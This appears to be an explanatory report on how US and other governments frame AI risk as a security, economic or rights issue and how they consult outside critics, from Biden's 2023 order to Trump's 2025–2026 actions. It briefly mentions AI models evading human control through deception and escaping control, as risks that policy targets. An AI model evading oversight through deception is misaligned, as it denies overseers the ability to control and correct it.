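# How national governments describe AI risk and consult outside critics when they make policy

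## What governments can decide about AI and how they ask for advice

National governments make much of their policy on artificial intelligence (AI) through the executive branch, meaning the president or prime minister, the ministries and the agencies. The executive issues orders and strategies, sets conditions on what the state buys, writes detailed rules under existing laws and makes agreements with AI companies. In these documents, officials describe AI mainly as a danger to national security, an economic contest or a source of harm to citizens. Before they decide, they often seek advice from outsiders, including people who work for AI companies and people who have publicly opposed what those companies do. The United States has the fullest public record of these descriptions and consultations.

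### What an executive can do without a new law

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president, usually to the agencies. It can carry the force of law only where the president draws on a power granted by the Constitution or delegated by Congress, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), which was written for members of Congress. No statute obliges the president to consult the public first, and the customary review happens inside the government. The White House budget office circulates a draft among interested agencies, which commonly produces at least three versions, and Justice Department lawyers then check its legality. A later president can easily revoke an order. President Joe Biden's long 2023 order on AI is now defunct, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

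A strategy sets goals and assigns tasks to agencies, but it binds nobody outside the government. Donald Trump's administration released an AI Action Plan in July 2025 and a National Cyber Strategy in March 2026. Procurement rules have more force, because companies must meet them to sell to the government. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mentions one such rule, a July 2025 order that stops federal agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

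Agency rules reach further still, because private companies must obey them whether or not they sell to the government. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule, or regulation, as a binding requirement that an agency issues to carry out a law passed by Congress. The agency needs authority from a statute to issue a rule, and it must usually follow a public procedure.

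Voluntary agreements need no statute. In 2023 the Biden administration secured promises from seven AI companies in July and eight more in September. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the main promises, which include testing products before release, guarding against cyberattack and labelling AI-generated content. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered agencies the same day to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", which means that the companies promised to follow it but are not legally required to.

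An executive can set up substantial arrangements for reviewing AI models before any legislature votes, even if companies take part voluntarily. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to work out a voluntary framework with developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The framework would give the government early access to those models. The order ruled out any compulsory licence or pre-clearance, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, stressed that companies can choose whether to take part. But the order also set up secret benchmarks under the National Security Agency and a review window before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called this "significant institutional architecture".

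### Three ways to describe the same model

Political scientists and communication scholars call a way of describing an issue a frame. Many of them use the definition in Entman (1993), *Framing*, that to frame an issue is to select some parts of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, to promote a particular reading. According to Entman, a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though it need not do all four. His example was the cold-war frame in American news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral charge and US support for the other side was the remedy.

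If an AI model finds exploitable flaws in common software faster than engineers can repair them, officials could agree on all the facts about it and still describe it in at least three ways.

| | Security frame | Economic frame | Rights-and-harms frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A hostile state could attack power grids or military networks | Breaches cost businesses money, and rivals abroad may master the technology first | Patients and bank customers could lose their privacy, savings or care |
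| Cause | Foreign adversaries and criminals | Poor software, slow adoption and burdensome rules | A company that released a dangerous product without enough care |
| Moral judgement | The state must defend the nation | It is wrong to squander a lead or stifle inventors | Nobody should bear the cost of a risk they never accepted |
| Remedy | Secret testing and early government access | Investment in defensive tools and light regulation | Independent audits, liability and compensation |

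Real documents mix these frames. In its fact sheet on the June 2026 order, which deals with this kind of capability, the White House combined the first two by promising to protect critical systems from adversaries "without burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation". The fact sheet describes rural hospitals and community banks as operators that need better cyber defences, but it does not mention the patients and depositors whose data a thief might take. Biden's 2023 order also promoted innovation and American leadership, but AGORA summarises it as an attempt to do so while preserving privacy, limiting discrimination by algorithms and addressing disruption to jobs.

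What a government leaves out matters in its consultations as well as in its wording. Entman pointed to the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when politicians and the press considered only two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later. Anyone who proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside that debate and had little chance of influencing policy. A critic who asks for compensation for victims may be in a similar position if the government has asked only how to strengthen cyber defence.

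Entman's best-known evidence that wording affects people's choices was an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described a programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. The effect was large, but the participants were answering a hypothetical question with two options, whereas ministers have to consider advisers, budgets and opponents. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone who read it.

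### From the private meeting to the town hall

Forms of government consultation differ in who may take part, whether the public can see the advice, and whether the government replies. American law treats each form differently.

Private meetings are the least open way for governments to ask for advice. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other AI companies in early August 2026, and that the meeting produced a new voluntary framework. The administration kept the framework confidential. Federal rules on advisory committees exempt groups that officials gather to hear individual advice or to exchange facts, so they do not require officials to publish or answer what participants say. Critics sometimes get private meetings too, as a group did with Biden in June 2023.

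An advisory body is a group of outsiders whom the government appoints to give advice but not to make decisions. Many such groups in the United States fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act requires a fair balance of viewpoints among the members, at least 15 days' notice of each meeting, detailed minutes, and meetings and records open to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024). There are exceptions, such as when a discussion might disclose trade secrets, and committees closed 71.1% of their meetings in fiscal 2014, according to FAS's *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* (2015). That figure is old and covers committees on every subject, including panels that review grant applications and have good reason to meet in private. When a presidential committee issues a public report,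 the president must tell Congress what he proposes to do about it, or why he will do nothing. The Congressional Research Service found no similar duty for committees set up in other ways, and presidential directives accounted for only 3% of the 1,021 committees in fiscal 2023.

A request for information (RFI) is an agency's open call for written views. Anyone can respond, but the agency has no legal duty to answer the comments. The Trump administration used an RFI to gather ideas for its 2025 AI Action Plan. Most agencies post their RFIs and the comments they receive on a public website, regulations.gov, but Tran and colleagues had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments on AI that agencies had not made public. Other countries run similar exercises under other names. Australia's government often publishes a discussion paper and invites submissions. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson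 and Moreno, 2025), which compares AI consultations in three countries, notes that Canada, for privacy reasons, does not publish all the comments it receives.

Notice-and-comment, the procedure for making binding agency rules, places the strongest duties on agencies. The *Administrative Procedure Act* requires an agency to publish notice of a proposed rule, accept written "data, views, or arguments", consider them and issue a concise statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. In *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n*, the Supreme Court added that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". Levin, a legal scholar, observed that courts had previously looked at such replies when judging whether a rule was arbitrary, and that *Perez* made replying a separate procedural duty.

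A government that must respond to comments does not have to act on them. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited a public comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will hold up in court.

The procedure also exempts military and foreign affairs, government contracts and grants, and general statements of policy. Richards notes that courts cannot directly review the president's own actions under the Act. Executive orders, strategies and voluntary agreements therefore fall outside the procedure, and recent presidents have used these most visibly on AI. They have relied least on rulemaking, which carries the strongest right to an answer.

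Public forums, such as town halls and open roundtables, let people speak to officials and hear one another. Officials must follow notice-and-comment rules when a hearing is part of a rulemaking, but not when they hold a free-standing town hall. Such a town hall can also leave less of a record than a call for written submissions. During Australia's 2023 consultation on responsible AI, 345 people joined a virtual town hall and about 200 more attended roundtables, some of which included ministers. The government published 447 of the 510 written submissions but released no details of the people who took part in these forums, so Aaronson and Moreno could not establish who any of them were.

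### How much influence a government promises

Legal duties say little about how much influence the public should expect. For that, officials and researchers often turn to a scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body for people who run consultations. IAP2 (2022) arranges participation in five levels, each with a promise to the public:

- Inform: the government gives people balanced information and promises to keep them informed.
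- Consult: it asks for feedback, and promises to listen and to explain how that feedback influenced the decision.
- Involve: it works with people throughout, and promises that the options it develops will directly reflect their concerns.
- Collaborate: it shares the work of developing options and choosing among them, and promises to adopt advice "to the maximum extent possible".
- Empower: it leaves the final decision to the public and promises to carry it out.

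IAP2 holds that each level can be legitimate, depending on the goals, the time and resources available, and how much people care about the decision. A government should be judged by whether it keeps the promise that goes with the level it has chosen. A plain RFI can fall short even of "consult". IAP2 lists public comment as a technique for that level, but an agency that collects comments and never explains what it did with them has kept only half the promise. Notice-and-comment comes closer to keeping it, since the agency must answer significant points. An advisory committee may get nearer to collaboration in practice, although US law leaves the final decision with officials.

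Users of the scale criticized parts of it in a 2025 review, IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution*. Participants liked the scale's clarity but asked for stronger promises to the public and a design that does not look like a ladder. Some wanted to reconsider the words "consult" and "empower".

### Who the outside critics are

An outside critic is a person or group that has publicly opposed the conduct or products of the large AI companies and has no commercial stake in those companies. This definition excludes some prominent people who are worried about AI. Basu called Dario Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development, but Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the large AI companies.

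Critics concerned with discrimination and rights look at how AI affects people now, for example when a landlord or an employer uses it to screen applicants. They tend to want audits for bias, limits on surveillance and a way to appeal. Critics concerned with catastrophic risk worry that models could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. They favour testing before release, and sometimes licences or a pause. Critics of market power object to the concentration of computing power, data and money in a few firms, and favour remedies under competition law. Others speak for workers, artists or children, and often make specific demands, such as a say over automation at work, payment for the use of a recorded voice, or safer design for young users.

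These groups can agree on procedure. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. The signatories included the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Tech Oversight Project, the National Association of Voice Actors, the youth group Design It For Us, and free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and lead to regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to benefit themselves.

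The same coalition seems much less likely to agree on what the framework should contain. Requiring a licence for frontier models might reassure people who fear catastrophe, but giant companies can afford one more easily than start-ups can, and critics of market power want to avoid giving them that advantage. Openly releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, helps small developers, but the release can't be undone if the model turns out to be dangerous. Some rights advocates have complained that talk of future disasters draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. So a government can truthfully report that it met its critics after hearing only one kind, and a policy that satisfies one group may go against what another wants.

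How governments describe AI and whether they listen to critics matter to policy only if they change what governments do. Officials may settle on a policy first and then describe AI in terms that suit it, and they may listen to critics but do only what they would have done anyway.

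## Theories of what security and economic framing do to policy

Several theories explain how a description of AI could change what a government does. Securitisation theory, which predates the current debate about AI, holds that leaders can win support for unusual measures by presenting an issue as a threat to survival. Some critics of the AI industry argue that talk of a race with China weakens regulation. Theories of regulatory capture focus on who informs and pressures officials, and allow that official language may have little effect of its own.

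### Securitisation theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the fullest account of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In his earlier *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compared calling something a security problem to making a promise or naming a ship, because in each case saying the words is itself an act. An official who calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. He warned that people in power can easily use this claim for their own ends, since they also decide what counts as a danger.

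An analyst who applies the theory looks for four things:

- the securitising actor, who declares that a threat exists
- the referent object, which is whatever the threat endangers, often the state
- the audience, whose agreement the actor needs
- the extraordinary measures that the audience's agreement makes possible

A speech alone can only attempt to securitise an issue. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of later research, quotes the 1998 book's rule that an issue counts as securitised "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". In a 2003 definition quoted by Stritzel (2007), Buzan and Wæver also require a political community to share the belief that something it values faces an "existential threat".

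According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), securitisation theory sorts issues into three categories: non-political issues, which most politicians ignore; political issues, which governments handle through ordinary decisions and budgets; and securitised issues. Issues can move into and out of the securitised category, and campaigners sometimes try to push an issue into it to get attention. Wæver doubted that this always helps. Calling pollution a security matter, for example, brings to mind an enemy and a defence, and gives the state a leading role.

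The audience is the hardest part of the theory to test. Under the 1998 book's definition, a claim needs only enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, and *‘Securitization’ revisited* argues that nobody has specified how to measure this. There may also be several audiences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair won over Parliament but not the British public, so he had formal permission without moral support. One researcher, Jackson, proposed treating a change in policy as the sign that an audience had agreed. But that would be circular in a study of whether security language changes policy, because the same event would be both the evidence of acceptance and its result. A fair test needs separate evidence of acceptance, such as a vote or a poll that came before the measure.

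Another common criticism of the theory is that officials often make security policy through bureaucratic routine, without any dramatic announcement. Gad and Petersen (2011) found this criticism when they read 83 journal articles on the theory for *Concepts of politics in securitization studies*. It seems relevant to AI, because an export licence or a secret testing programme, like the one in Trump's June 2026 order, could affect companies more than any speech.

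### Applying the theory to the AI race

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz argued that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, and warned against "European-style regulations" for AI developers. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects many such statements. The securitising actors include members of Congress, the Trump administration and AI companies such as OpenAI, which told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The referent object is American technological leadership, which these speakers tie to national security, arguing that an authoritarian state could use stronger AI for weapons, spying and propaganda. They present China as the threat and domestic regulation as part of the danger, because it could slow American companies.

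Congress is the audience that can change the law, while voters, state governments and allies can make a policy easier or harder to carry out. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would lose the AI race without it. The House passed the ban that May, but the ban never became law. In the theory's terms, its supporters tried to securitise the issue and won over only part of the audience they needed. Even the House vote is weak evidence that members believed the warning, because the ban was one provision in a large tax and spending bill.

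The measures fit the theory less well. Buzan and his co-authors had in mind emergency steps that break the normal rules, whereas people who make the race argument mostly want governments to refrain from making rules. Secret testing, export controls and decisions without public comment come closer to what the theory describes. Much race language also isn't about survival. Someone who says regulation will make American companies lose customers is using an economic frame, and securitisation theory applies only if the speaker links that loss to the nation's safety.

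*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. It predicts that audiences will accept claims about abstract threats more readily than claims that familiar commercial products are dangerous, because they have no direct experience that contradicts the abstract claims. If so, a government could more easily declare an emergency over a future system than over a chatbot that millions of people use. The paper also predicts that rivalry between major powers makes audiences more receptive to threat claims.

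Acceptance of a security framing does not determine what officials do next. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that securitisation explains how AI reached the top of the agenda, while each country's existing institutions shape the response. They measured which words appear near one another in official texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most strongly associated with "health" in European Union texts and with "robustness" in American ones, while the equivalent term in Chinese texts was associated with "stability". This suggests that governments can use the same word while regulating different things. However, some of the contrast may come from the kinds of document compared, since a binding European law naturally contains more about certification than a US executive order does.

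### The case that race language weakens regulation

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this case in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the effects of talking about a race from those of an actual race. Talk of a race could crowd out careful debate and public consultation, and might persuade governments to start racing when they could have cooperated. An actual race would give developers a reason to cut corners on safety.

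This argument assumes that governments respond to the language itself as well as to what their rivals do, and that premise is the hardest to establish. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that race language partly reflected real events, such as China's announcement of national goals for AI. If rivalry and race language grow together, it's hard to tell which one weakened a rule. A change of president helps a little to separate them, because the language can change overnight while the rival stays the same. But a new president also brings different policy preferences, which may long predate the language.

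Abiri asks whether deregulation would deliver the security that its supporters promise. He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that governments should put off safety rules until they have secured a lead, and argues that it makes sense only if three things are true:

- A period of faster development produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers down enough to affect the race.
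- Reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri rejects all three. His evidence against lasting leads is fairly good. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year, though part of that drop probably occurred because the top models were nearing the maximum score. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a country used even a short lead to protect its infrastructure or make a military breakthrough. But he argues that in practice weaker rules would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term,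 help people build bioweapons later, and leave governments less able to control very advanced AI.

His case is weakest on whether rules slow developers down, because most of the evidence comes from other industries. He points out that the median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. But this compares slow regulation with faster regulation, so it doesn't show how quickly companies would move with no review. He also cites a British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision. Its participants raised 15% more funding, but this is weak evidence of how mandatory safety tests would affect a company training a frontier model.

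The most relevant AI example, however, suggests that regulation can put a lead at risk. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while Chinese regulators completed a security assessment. Abiri uses the delay to show that China regulates its companies too, which is a good answer to claims that Chinese AI is unregulated. But if leads last only months, as he argues, a six-month delay could be enough to lose one. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models cleared review within weeks once the paperwork was standard, so the delay may have come largely from setting up a new system.

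Even if all three of Abiri's premises are right, they show only that deregulation is a bad bet, not that race language caused any government to deregulate. His evidence for that causal claim is mainly what officials and companies said and when they said it. He notes that China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and content controls. He connects this to competition with the United States, but acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts.

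Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that claims about an AI race also change who decides how much danger is acceptable. They start from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped create modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure risks and political institutions should decide which ones society will accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that governments have not yet agreed on which AI risks are acceptable, so AI companies have substituted looser methods of their own.

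One of Khlaaf and Myers West's examples is the safety case. In traditional engineering, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The required standard can be numerical. At the highest of four common safety levels, a protective system may fail between 0.001% and 0.01% of the times it is needed. They object that AI companies have used the same term for claims such as a model not causing a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a numerical limit or defining catastrophe. They argue that the supposed race with China makes these methods acceptable because it leads officials to treat rapid adoption as proof of national strength.

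In the history that Khlaaf and Myers West rely on, Starr proposed numerical limits for nuclear power during a real arms race, so rivalry does not automatically lower safety standards. It may do so only where nobody has set a limit beforehand and officials depend on companies for expertise, which is roughly how Khlaaf and Myers West describe AI. They also distinguish experts from decision-makers, but the two roles were not completely separate in Starr's day, since he himself recommended the nuclear limit they give as an example.

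### When security language brings more oversight

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use a security frame to argue against a race for dominance. They expect that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. They want governments to keep track of advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and encourage companies to block malicious use. A purely economic frame gives officials little reason to adopt such controls, which cost money and restrict sales. But controls aimed at terrorists and hostile states would not help someone wrongly rejected by a hiring algorithm. A security frame may therefore increase oversight of some dangers without addressing others.

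Some historical evidence supports the idea that security fears can widen debate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed giving an international body control over all dangerous nuclear activity, a proposal that would normally have seemed naive. Researchers now cite that period to argue that ambitious controls on AI deserve consideration. But the nuclear plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

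Some of the rivalry is also real. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because the technology has so many civilian uses, but agree that an arms race could develop in military applications. An official who talks about competition over those applications may be describing it accurately.

Speakers can also use race language to win support for safety measures. In his farewell address, Biden called for safeguards on AI and said that America must lead its development ahead of China. Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He opposed a pause but asked for testing and auditing of powerful models. Abiri thinks this framing encourages acceleration, but it might equally have made testing acceptable to senators who would have rejected other arguments for it. Researchers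 can't settle the matter just by counting references to China. They also need to record which measures each speaker asked for.

### Capture, and how to tell it from agreement

Companies may also shape policy directly, and officials may then choose a frame to justify it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. A licence that start-ups can't afford would be one example.

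In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how companies can capture a regulator by overloading it with information. Notice-and-comment rulemaking requires US agencies to consider significant comments, but little stops a company from submitting an enormous amount of technical material. Officials have to work through it all, while small groups lack the resources to check or answer it and may drop out. The officials then deal mostly with the industry, even if nobody has lied or offered a bribe.

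Wagner's mechanism should be weaker for a request for information, since officials can ignore a very long submission. But AI companies also have the advantage of knowing things about their unreleased models that officials can't find out elsewhere. A security frame could strengthen this advantage. If officials define the problem as a model's ability to break into computer networks, they need the developer's test results, whereas they can learn a good deal about unfair treatment of tenants from the tenants themselves.

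The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued against inferring capture just because a policy matches what companies asked for. In his work on product approval, he showed that an agency can favour large, established firms without being under their control, for example because it already knows them well. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a higher standard of proof. A researcher should explain what the public interest required, then show that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to bring it about.

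Few claims about AI policy could currently meet this standard. A rule might match a company's submission because the company had a good argument, or because officials already agreed. To tell which, researchers would need early drafts and records of meetings, which governments often keep private. They would also need a defensible view of the public interest, and critics of AI companies disagree about that among themselves.

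Advisers can also influence a decision by changing how many options officials consider. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke contrasted the issue advocate, who uses expertise to argue for a particular choice, with the honest broker, who sets out a wider range of choices and explains what each would involve. Pielke saw advocacy as a normal part of democracy, but he objected to advocates who present their preferences as if they followed from the science alone.

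AI companies and their critics both usually act as issue advocates, so adding a few critics to a meeting does not by itself balance the advice. It can still widen the choice if the critics bring options that nobody else would raise, such as compensation for people harmed by an AI system. Pielke thought that committees with varied members were often better placed than individuals to act as honest brokers. One practical way to judge a consultation is therefore to compare the options under discussion before and after officials heard from outsiders.

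### Four predictions

These theories lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

1. When a government moves from a rights-and-harms frame to a security or economic frame, it will weaken binding protections against injuries such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The prediction fails if those protections survive the change in language, or if the government had already weakened them before its language changed.
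2. Governments that use a security frame will create more testing and access requirements for dangerous AI capabilities than governments that rely on an economic frame, and will publish less about the results. It fails if economic framing produces just as many of these requirements, or if the security-minded governments are equally open.
3. As officials use more security language, they will give outside critics a smaller share of meetings and advisory seats, and give the public less time to comment. It fails if critics keep their share and comment periods stay the same length.
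4. When a government changes a draft after consulting, it will adopt more of the requests made by companies that supplied extensive technical material than of those made by outside critics. It fails if critics win changes at a similar rate, or if the companies' apparent successes were already in the draft before they commented.

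## How US presidential documents have described AI risk since 2023

Testing the first two predictions requires a dated record of changes in a government's language. The White House has produced a good one, because two presidents from different parties issued seven major AI documents in just under three years. Entman's four questions, about problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy, apply to each document. It also helps to ask which agency must act, since officials can mention a risk without assigning anyone to address it.

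### Biden's order of October 2023

In Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Joe Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and threaten national security. The causes he named included careless developers and users, dominant firms that might use their control of chips and data against competitors, and foreign hackers. He used his strongest moral language on civil rights, writing that his administration would not "tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage" people who already lacked equal opportunity.

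The remedies were much less even. On discrimination, privacy and consumer protection, Biden's guiding principles mostly promised to enforce existing laws and add "appropriate safeguards". The toughest new duties for companies came in the security part of the order. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to have the Secretary of Commerce collect information from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, for example by:

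- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, which would enable powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception.

Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, this applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. No publicly known model had reached the first threshold at the time.

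The order's list of risks would probably place it under the rights-and-harms frame, but its compulsory duties for AI developers, taken alone, would make it a security document.

Biden also told agencies to consider, where feasible, the views of civil society and labour unions, as well as industry and academia. The security part told the Secretary of Energy to consult civil society, as appropriate, about testing tools, but mentioned only experts from companies, universities and government when it described a new advisory board on critical infrastructure.

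### The national security memorandum of October 2024

Order 14110 required a follow-up document on national security, and on 24 October 2024 Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The White House addressed it to the vice president, cabinet secretaries and other senior officials, so its instructions were for the government itself.

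In the memorandum, Biden warned that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors if its security agencies were slow to adopt AI. He also treated those agencies as a possible source of harm. A companion framework prohibited some uses of AI, such as taking humans out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

Biden made the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up in late 2023, the main contact for AI developers on testing. He told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. He also told the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. Donald Trump gave the NSA a similar job about nineteen months later.

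Summaries of the memorandum have emphasised different themes in it. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, took it as a sign that the administration was serious about the danger of losing a global AI race. The Benton Institute's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gave more space to protecting civil rights, civil liberties and privacy.

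Counting the risk themes in a document doesn't show which ones matter more. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* assigns nine risk factors to the memorandum, and AGORA also assigns nine to Order 14110. But the two documents differ in emphasis, since the memorandum is about intelligence and the military, while the order also covers landlords and employers.

### Trump's order of January 2025, coded line by line

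Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 through Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. People often credit the revocation to Order 14179, which he signed three days later. In Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of "global AI dominance". He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. The order placed no new duties on companies and named no rival country.

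Researchers who study frames usually assign labels, called codes, to each passage so that they can compare documents. The opening "Purpose" sections of Executive Orders 14110 and 14179 are good to compare because each president used that section to explain why he was acting.

| | Order 14110 | Order 14179 | Where two readers could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Irresponsible use could worsen "societal harms" and threaten national security | Existing policies are "barriers" to innovation, and AI could carry "ideological bias" | Is ideological bias an injury to users or an obstacle to American leadership? |
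| Cause | People who use AI irresponsibly | Earlier government policy, and whoever builds "social agendas" into AI | Does "irresponsible use" in Order 14110 mean companies that deploy AI, or customers who misuse it? |
| Moral judgement | Anyone who wants AI's benefits has to deal with its risks | Free markets and enterprise made America a leader and deserve room to work | Trump only implies this, so a strict coder might record no moral judgement |
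| Remedy | A "society-wide effort" to reduce the risks | Revoke the policies and act to keep the lead | Is a general call for effort specific enough to count as a remedy? |

The word "bias" is the hardest to compare across these documents. Biden listed it beside discrimination, so he probably meant that AI might treat some groups of people unfairly. Trump meant a political slant in what AI systems produce. Counting how often the word appears would miss this change in meaning.

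Two careful coders could also classify Trump's sentence differently. One might put it under the economic frame because it begins "To maintain this leadership". The other might choose the rights-and-harms frame because citizens would receive the slanted answers. The word "leadership" is itself ambiguous, since Trump's policy statement gives both economic competitiveness and national security as reasons for wanting it.

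A research team can reduce such disagreements by writing a rule in advance, such as coding the goal stated in the same sentence and allowing two frames where the president gives two goals. Two people should then code the passages separately and report how often they agree beyond chance, commonly measured by Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If two coders agreed on 80 of 100 passages and would have agreed on 50 by chance, kappa would be 0.6, which would leave a fair amount of doubt about any single passage. A second editor has not yet reviewed AGORA's labels for Order 14110 and the 2024 memorandum.

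### A new name for the Safety Institute, and the AI Action Plan

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that develops technical standards. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security", but much of the work he gave the centre was about national security. It would still be the main contact for AI companies and make voluntary testing agreements with them, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules he considered burdensome to American companies.

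The institute's testing changed less than its new name suggests. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2025, the renamed centre had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer.

Trump's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, was published that same month and described the chief problem as the risk that America might lose its lead over its rivals, above all China. It attributed this risk to burdensome federal and state rules, slow construction of data centres and power supplies, and adversaries' access to American chips. Its remedies were mostly deregulation, investment, exports and tighter enforcement of export controls. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guide to managing AI risk, which Biden's order had told agencies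 to build on.

The plan also had a substantial section on security, which warned that the most powerful models might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and weapons development. It asked CAISI to work with other agencies to evaluate those models. A year later, the White House summarised the plan in one sentence as a call to find and remove "onerous regulations", and did not mention the evaluations.

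### State laws become the problem

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI. The White House described the problem as an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by differing state laws. The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying the law might force AI models to give false results. Biden, by contrast, had presented discrimination by AI as an injury that government should prevent.

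The order also asked White House advisers to write recommendations for Congress. Trump wanted a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws, prevent censorship, and protect children, copyright holders and local communities. The White House published the resulting legislative framework in March 2026. Since it was a proposal to Congress, it gave no agency new powers.

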